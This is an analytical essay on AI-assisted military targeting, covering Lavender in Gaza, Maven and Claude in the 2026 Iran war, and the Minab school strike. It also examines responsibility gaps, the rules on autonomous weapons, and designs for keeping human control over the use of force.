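These accounts are partly compatible, because the army's rules can define a database as an aid to analysts while tired officers treat it as a list of targets. But the officers and the army contradict each other on whether a system tried to predict who was a militant. Abraham cites a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which the head of an Israeli intelligence unit's AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous" people by their similarity to known militants. The lecture supports the officers' account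 of what the software could do, but not their account of how long anyone spent checking its results after October 2023. No independent inquiry has published the system's records.

When the officers cited a 10% error rate, they evidently meant that about one in ten of the names Lavender marked was wrong, which would be 3,700 out of 37,000 if the sample was representative. Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine, calls this a "false positive rate", a term that usually means the share of non-militants who were wrongly marked. In a population of more than two million, 10% would be about 200,000 people, far more than Lavender is said to have marked in total. The error rate also depends on how "militant" is defined. One of Abraham's sources objected that the training data included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

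If the officers had only 20 seconds for each name, it was because their superiors wanted many targets quickly, not because they faced an incoming missile, as a Patriot crew does. The officers also said that the army allowed strikes on family homes and, early in the war, accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The army rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. If the officers are right about what the army allowed, those rules could have caused far more civilian deaths than Lavender's errors, because they would have applied even to names that were correct. Lavender would have supplied enough names for the army to apply the rules on a large scale.

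### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), said that American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. He credited AI tools with cutting tasks from hours or days to seconds, and promised that people will always decide what to shoot and when (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). He did not name the tools. In April, he told a Pentagon briefing that "humans are always in the loop" (New Kerala, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, 2026).

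Journalists identified the main system as the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven and now combines more than 150 sources of data. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the work that the system speeds up. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that must not be hit, such as schools. Specialists match weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for each unit. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials as saying that Maven identified the most important targets and helped to choose weapons.

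It is less clear what Claude, the language model made by the American company Anthropic, did within Maven. The *Washington Post*, as quoted by Reece (2026), cited two people who said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and given their coordinates. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that makes Maven's other parts easier to use. In *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up target lists.

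These accounts may conflict less than they seem, because "Maven powered by Claude" can describe the whole system without specifying which part ranked the targets. Many of the other reports add no evidence. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) repeats the *Post*'s account, and The Decoder relies on that account and the *Guardian*'s reporting. Counting each article separately would give the *Post*'s sources too much weight.

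In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company doesn't know exactly how the military used its models, but he thinks the military obeyed the principle that a person makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he can't know whether the military obeyed that principle without knowing how it used the models. He could know that American policy requires human approval, but not how much that approval involved in any particular strike.

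### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation. Trump has disputed that the United States was responsible, saying "I don't think it was us" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, July 2026). But Tomahawk missiles, satellite pictures and the military's preliminary findings point to the United States.

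The evidence is also strong that outdated intelligence led to the attack. The building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. A wall separated it from the base by 2016 or 2017, and by 2018 satellite pictures showed painted walls and a football pitch. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target, and that Centcom officers used the agency's data to set the coordinates. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

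Accounts of the intelligence behind the strike on the Iranian school differ. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. Imagery from 2019 should have shown the changes, so the images may have been older or too poor to show them. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had acted on information that a senior commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* adds that, in the mission's view, the school was the intended point of impact. The US government rejects the mission's report.

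Bloomberg gives the most specific account of AI's part, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old military label, and it came out of the system as a recommended target for the first day. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

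On this account, people had mislabelled the school as a base years earlier, and Maven passed the label on and gave the building a high priority. Staff who assumed the data were current because no warning appeared made an error of omission, like the students in Skitka's flight simulator. In March, officials had told The New York Times that the mistake was due to human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Both accounts can be true if the software carried out its task and the staff misunderstood what that task was.

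Nobody has publicly shown that Claude processed the Minab site. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, a legal analysis, notes that the attack did not necessarily involve the version of Maven that uses Claude. Centcom declined to comment when journalists asked in March whether AI had played a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The person who approved the strike has not been named. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), but his belief is weak evidence.

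Orders and staffing explain the mistake at least as much as the software does. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the mistake. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of missteps, so some began before Centcom relied on the current version of Maven.

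It is also unknown how long anyone spent on this target. An article in War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by the first day's thousand strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure describes the pace of the campaign, but it would be the time available for each decision only if one person had made them all, one after another, that day. Ten teams working in parallel would have had more than 14 minutes for each target. Planners had also recommended the school as a first-day target, so they must have considered it before the attack began.

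### Where the choice was made

| | Time to decide | Who formally decided | Was the machine right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | 3 min 40 s | The captain | Yes, in what it measured |
| Patriot and the Tornado | About 1 min | The battery's crew | No |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | None after the launchers were ready | Nobody approved the shot itself | No |
| Lavender (as officers describe it) | About 20 s | Intelligence officers | For about nine names in ten |
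| Minab | Unknown | Someone at Centcom, as far as is known | No, it passed on a wrong label |

One way to compare the cases is to ask what would probably have happened without the machine's output. The Patriot crew had no other reason to think the Tornado was a missile, so the machine's classification largely determined the decision to fire before anyone approved it. Without Lavender, the Israeli army would still have had its reported policy on civilian deaths, but fewer names to apply it to. Without Maven, the American database would still have listed the school at Minab as a military site, but planners might have chosen it later, or spent long enough on the target list for someone to look at a recent picture.

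They might have missed the mistake anyway. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Centcom's planners seem to have made a similar assumption about the data or the software. People relied on unchecked intelligence long before AI, but a system that produces target lists in minutes lets them do so for many more targets.

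A machine can also affect a decision by finding something that people have missed. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an American raid near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, in which software from Project Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had not seen. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were all farm workers driving home, a claim the military rejected. If he is right, people misjudged who was in a vehicle that the software had correctly detected, and they might never have considered attacking it without the software.

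Bode warns that the idea of a human in the loop draws attention to the end of a decision and away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. In the Minab strike, for example, the decisive error seems to have happened years before anyone approved the strike. An officer who examined the recommendation carefully but saw only the information in Maven might have approved it too.

### When people overruled the machine

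In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar had not detected any. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Petrov later admitted he had not been certain. It is unclear how close the false alarm came to causing a war, because most of the story comes from his own account and he had the authority only to report a launch, not to order a response.

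American officers faced a similar problem in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip made warning displays show large numbers of Soviet missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers checked the satellites and radars that fed the displays and found no sign of an attack. They could check the information without relying on the displays, as the commander at the farm can with the radio receiver. The Patriot crew had no such check and had less time to look for one.

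People would sometimes have done better to follow the machine, as the crew of the Vincennes probably would have. Software might also have prevented the strike on Minab if it had compared the main database with the analyst's note from 2019. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The claim is plausible, but it comes from an anonymous source and includes no figures for how many errors the function found or missed.

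### What the record leaves out

These cases are a poor guide to how often machines and people go wrong. Governments investigate disasters, and reporters write about them, but when an officer rejects a bad recommendation to fire, there may be no public record. Armed forces also announce successes and classify the details, so both their claims and their critics' claims are hard to test.

Secrecy can also hide the use of software for years. According to Shabibi, Maven's part in the Barisha raid only became public in 2026. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examines early American use of AI in Somalia and finds no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. According to the title, civilian harm increased when the military introduced AI, but this does not show that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed.

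Air Force Times reports that Pentagon data published in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old, and newer versions may do better. The figures would not help to explain Minab, where the building was easy to see and the mistake was about what people used it for.

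The Pentagon's report on Minab might settle some of this. In October 2026, officials had nearly finished it but planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Even so, one report would not show how often people at Centcom rejected Maven's recommendations. Rejecting 500 of 1,500 would mean they were making real choices, while rejecting five of 1,005 would mean either that the recommendations were very good or that approval was a formality. Cooper's public totals could not distinguish these cases, because both would lead to 1,000 strikes and the totals count only the targets his forces hit.

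## Can rules and system design keep people responsible for the decision?

Someone approved most of the attacks in these cases, but an approval doesn't show that the person could fairly be held responsible for the result. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and they had no easy way to check the wrong label the aircraft had been given. Some philosophers argue that when a machine contributes this much to a killing, nobody may be fairly responsible for it. Lawyers, engineers and governments have tried to prevent this through rules and system design.

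### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people can ordinarily be held responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. A manufacturer that fits a lift with a weak cable can be held responsible on this basis. But a machine that learns in use keeps changing the rules it follows, and eventually neither its makers nor its operators can predict its behaviour well enough. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what they do.

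Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose that the launcher software could fire by itself and destroyed the farmer's lorry. Sparrow's argument would run as follows:

1. Soldiers may kill in war only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. The only candidates are the designers, the commander and the machine.
3. The designers can't fairly answer if they warned of the weapon's limits, or if it made choices they could not foresee.
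4. The commander can't fairly answer if the weapon chose the target itself.
5. The machine can't answer, because nothing anyone could do to it would count as punishment.

Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow's argument about the commander is the easiest part to dispute. Since more than nine in ten of the launcher software's flags are false, a commander who let it fire at every flag would know that most strikes would hit lorries, without knowing which ones. A gunner who shells a village can't say which house the shell will hit either, but is still responsible for the deaths. Sparrow allows that armies could assign such risks to the commander, but he thinks this becomes less fair as weapons become more autonomous. His argument is stronger for errors that no test suggested, for example if the software mistook a lorry for a launcher because of a pattern painted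 on the lorry's roof.

Matthias's premise about learning only loosely fits current systems. Most networks have fixed weights after training, so engineers can test the same version that soldiers will use. An AI agent that stores memories and revises its plans is closer to what he had in mind.

Both arguments also depend on what "responsible" means. Sparrow is mainly concerned with blame and punishment. Even if no one is to blame for the strike, the commander may still have to explain it, and a government may have to compensate the farmer's family.

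### Commanders, designers and states

One reply to Sparrow relies on command responsibility. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to machines because it presupposes a subordinate who committed a crime, which normally requires intent or knowledge. Commanders also cannot meet the duty to punish when the subordinate is software.

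The commander's own conduct is a simpler basis for responsibility, because putting a weapon into use is an act. If patrols report that four of the first ten vehicles struck were lorries, a commander who changes nothing can't claim ignorance. This argument works only if somebody has the job of finding out what the strikes hit and reporting back, because a commander who never learns this can claim ignorance.

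Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that developers and the civilian and military leaders who limit what an autonomous weapon can do should share responsibility for it, as people in a military hierarchy already do. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from the political choice to go to war to the strike itself. At the farm, several people can be asked to justify what they did: the engineers who chose the penalty for false alarms, the official who accepted test results from a set with as many launchers as lorries, and the commander who relied on the label.

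When enough people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. But sharing responsibility doesn't reduce it. Two people who push a car off a cliff are both fully responsible. The practical problem is that most contributors to a military system never meet, and few could have predicted the harm from what they knew.

A state can be held responsible even when no individual can. The 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes each party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should also pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons when no individual has committed a crime. She called these violations "war torts", after tort law, the branch of civil law that deals with compensation for harm. The farmer's family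 would not have to prove what anyone intended, but they would need a court with power over the foreign state, and usually no such court exists.

Together, these replies show that the responsibility gap is narrower than Sparrow claimed, but armed forces may still fail to hold the right people to account.

### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines who gets blamed in practice when automated systems fail. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it.

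One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators assumed the valve was shut, and much of the early blame fell on them.

A more recent case shows that the operator can be partly at fault. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a video. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattentive drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only person a court punished.

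An officer who spends 20 seconds approving each launcher report is in a similar position. An inquiry could truthfully find that the officer had authority to refuse and that the radio signal's bearing was available on another screen. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe this as giving a person an impossible task. A rule that a human must approve every strike can therefore produce someone to blame without giving anyone more control. This is the reverse of Sparrow's fear, because an organisation can always name someone as responsible, even if it is the wrong person.

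### Does machine killing weaken restraint?

Some engineers expect machines to behave better than soldiers. Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could follow the laws of war more reliably because they feel no fear, anger or wish for revenge. He could cite a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect.

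Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz reject this argument in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). They point out that people committed some of the worst killing in history calmly and by procedure. On their account, systematic killing leads people to place less value on those they target, because a system has to turn each person into a category it can process. It also erodes the moral agency of those who kill, who come to see themselves as carrying out a step in a process. Both effects weaken the restraint that keeps soldiers within the law when nobody is watching. They think autonomous weapons repeat these effects and in some cases strengthen them.

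In the farm example, an officer who has approved 200 launcher reports may no longer picture anyone in the vehicle. The calculation that makes one lorry as bad as four launchers also reduces a farmer's death to a number. But unlike with an unspoken attitude, other people can see the four and object that it should be 40.

The historical comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. An ideology usually marked the victims of past systematic killings for death, and procedure may have served that hatred more than it caused the killing. The Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender fit the claim about routine, but the officers were also acting under permissive orders after an attack that had enraged the country. A fairer test would compare units with the same orders but different software, and no published study does this.

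### What the rules require

The law of armed conflict already applies to AI. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) sets out. The 1977 protocol places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes the staff as well as the person who gives the final order. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available. If looking up the radio bearing takes 20 seconds and the commander has two minutes, the commander should look it up. These general rules do not require a person to approve each strike, and they did not change in 2026.

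The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version requires the military to design such systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, and it allows autonomous weapons after testing and, in most cases, a review by senior officials. Because the directive covers weapons, its main requirements do not apply to software that only labels vehicles for a commander. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, since this software now performs many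 of the functions that used to distinguish a weapon from a tool.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required yearly reviews after that. Public reporting does not show whether the Pentagon has issued the update. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what would offset the danger if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

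In April, the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The revision foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would put the human on the loop instead of in it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true because the passage about AI initiating actions is in a chapter about the future. The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them.

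Congress may define "appropriate" more exactly. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would have commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists what systems would have to provide: human supervision, a way to intervene or stop, fail-safes that allow manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy elsewhere. Committee approval does not make the draft law. The office that would have to test the systems also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

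Rules also need staff to apply them. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the Pentagon's six principles of responsible AI. But four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to represent them all, and some were at an early stage.

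International talks on lethal autonomous weapons moved forward in November 2026 but did not produce a treaty. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that on 21 November the convention's parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate one.

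The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one state can block a measure. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article that relies on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The ICRC counts 163 states behind a call for negotiations, based on an October resolution in a General Assembly committee, where a majority was enough and a vote did not commit any state to a text.

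### Conditions from AI developers

In 2026, the AI developer Anthropic, whose model Claude the military used within Maven, wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that the company must allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, drawing on the Associated Press.

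Trump's June memorandum turned the government's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum names no company, but the introduction above Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, describes the contract clause as largely a response to the Anthropic dispute. It also credits the memorandum with placing accountability for AI in the chain of command, but the clause on commanders' accountability concerns free speech, surveillance and privacy, and doesn't mention the use of force.

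Other suppliers have been willing to work with the Pentagon. In May, it signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* names OpenAI, Google and Oracle among the eight.

The government has a good argument about authority. Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and a commander can't plan around software that its maker might switch off in the middle of a battle. But a contract that excludes a use in advance is different from a hidden off switch. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails, and it is prudent to refuse to sell a product for a task it does badly. Such conditions are hard to enforce, however. Anthropic's chief executive has said the company doesn't know exactly how the military used its models in Iran, so it could hardly have detected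 a breach.

### Four remedies at the farm

Many proposals for keeping people responsible call for meaningful human control, which requires that people have enough information, time and authority to direct a use of force and answer for it. The UN experts now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Under either term, designers can place the human contribution at different points.

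| Remedy | What people must do | What the machine must do | Cost during the two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at the end | Judge every report | Show its evidence and wait | High |
| Choices across the system's life | Set, test and review its limits | Keep to them and keep records | Low |
| Intent fixed in advance | State the purpose, the limits and the risk they accept | Apply these to cases nobody described | Low, unless it has to ask |
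| Limits on tempo or tasks | Decide what to give up | Stop at the limit | Some launchers escape |

**Approval at the end** requires the commander to look at the vehicle, the bearing and the gap between them before ordering the strike. This works when one report arrives and two minutes are enough to check it. If a careful check takes 90 seconds, one officer can do 40 in an hour. When the software flags 60 vehicles in that hour, the officer must skip 20 or check each one less carefully, and people tend to follow a machine that is usually right. Designers should at least ensure that no strike takes place if the officer does not respond. The records in the Senate draft would then show what the officer had seen and for how long, which would also give some protection against unfair blame.

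**Choices across the system's life** let people decide when they are not in a hurry. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise during it. Prior control allows more thought but relies on older information. They recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. For the launcher software, a lawyer, an engineer and the commander would together replace the penalty of 0.05 with one that accounts for the farmer, test the detector on farm traffic, and put their names to the result. This work would use none of the two minutes. Prior control would also have suited the strike on Minab, because the decisive error there was years old.

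The early stages are under time pressure too. In September, Hegseth told the Pentagon to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information and to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memo concerns how quickly weapons reach troops and doesn't change the rules for firing them. Officials have reason to hurry, because drones kill people during delays. But the review was supposed to compensate for quick final decisions, and if armies shorten both, they leave no time for careful thought.

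Commanders can **fix their intent in advance** and treat the machine more like a subordinate. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the idea of human control assumes machines are simple and leads to micromanagement. They prefer to build on mission command, where the commander would set the acceptable risk as well as the intent. In the Australian doctrine they use, a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, while control has the narrower meaning of making sure others carry out orders.

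At dawn, the commander might order the system to protect the bridge until dusk by striking launchers within a marked area, provided that two independent sources agree that the target is a launcher, the estimated probability is at least 80% and no house stands within 200 metres. Otherwise, the system must ask the commander. If the probabilities are accurate, up to one strike in five could still hit the wrong vehicle, so a commander who authorises ten strikes accepts that about two may kill the wrong people. This is a definite choice that the commander can answer for. The order should also lapse if conditions change, because the enemy could use decoys, and most of the flagged vehicles might then not be launchers even though the scores on the screen stayed the same.

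The difficulty is how much the order leaves open. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare three weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launch, a naval mine explodes when it recognises a type of ship by its sound, and an uncrewed vessel attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. The vessel has to interpret the order in a way the torpedo doesn't. The researchers want people to make every moral decision, though machines may carry those decisions out. The order at the farm is close to the mine. It is safe because it is exact, but it doesn't cover refugees who come onto the road at noon. An order to "protect the bridge without harming civilians" does cover them, but the machine must judge how much risk is enough to hold fire. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Commanders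 trust lieutenants with broad orders partly because lieutenants have to account for how they interpret them.

**Limits on tempo or tasks** take some decisions away from the machine. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The nuclear clause in the Senate draft and Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons are limits of the same type. At the farm, the software could be allowed to track vehicles and shoot down incoming rockets, but not to attack anything on the ground. A tempo limit would tie the number of strikes to the number of checks. With one officer available, the headquarters would strike at most 40 vehicles an hour, even if the software found 60.

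Such limits are easy to state and comparatively easy to inspect. But they carry a risk that the other remedies are supposed to avoid, because some of the 20 unchecked vehicles may be launchers that fire on the commander's soldiers.

### Is approval a fatal delay?

The argument that speed requires autonomy is strongest in missile defence. A missile that appears over a ship's horizon 25 kilometres away at 900 metres a second arrives in about 28 seconds. Warships have carried guns that can fire automatically at such missiles since around 1980, and few people object, because a fast incoming missile is hard to mistake for a civilian. Van Diggelen and colleagues give two more reasons for autonomy: an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and there may be too many machines for the people available. The revised American doctrine extends the argument from speed to war in general, warning that the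 pace of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that when Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said war was changing faster than the process to support it.

Whether a delay is fatal depends on how sure the commander already is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. By the commander's values, an immediate strike is worth

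(0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 4) = −1

so it would be better to do nothing. The commander can instead ask for a second check that passes 90% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles, and strike only if the vehicle passes. Let *q* be the chance that a launcher fires or drives off in the meantime, and assume that a lorry stays where it is. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 0.9 × (1 − q) − (0.4 × 0.05 × 4) = 0.54(1 − q) − 0.08

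This is positive unless *q* is above about 85%, so the check would be worthwhile even if four in five launchers escaped while the commander waited. At a starting probability of 95%, an immediate strike is worth 0.75, and the check improves on that only if *q* is below about 11%. Waiting for approval therefore loses the most value when the evidence is already good, and a headquarters can save time by improving its routine evidence instead of dropping the check.

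The opposing argument is that fast mistakes also lose wars. A wrong strike uses up shells, reveals the battery's position and may kill allies, as the Patriot crews did. It can also create enemies. Luke Condra and colleagues (2010) compared districts of Afghanistan and estimated that an average incident in which international forces caused two civilian casualties led to about six more attacks in the district over the following six weeks. They found no such lasting effect in Iraq, so the effect varies between wars. An enemy that knows how quickly a force reacts can exploit this with decoys. The team in the Army War College game lost time because it was slow to abandon a plan the machine had produced in moments. In Boyd's model, the faster side gains an advantage only if it has understood the situation.

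The time pressure reported in Gaza and on the first day in Iran came largely from superiors' demands. A building that has stood in the same place for years will still be there tomorrow, so a tempo limit in such cases gives the enemy little advantage. The commander's superiors can impose that limit without anyone else's consent.

When both sides use fast machines, restraint by one side may not be enough. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down several per cent within minutes. An exchange in Chicago paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Paul Scharre has used this episode to explain how autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis before anyone intervened. The exchange could stop every trader at once because it ran the market. No one has that power over two armies, so a pause that binds both has to come from an agreement.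 The UN experts have until 2028 to propose such an agreement.
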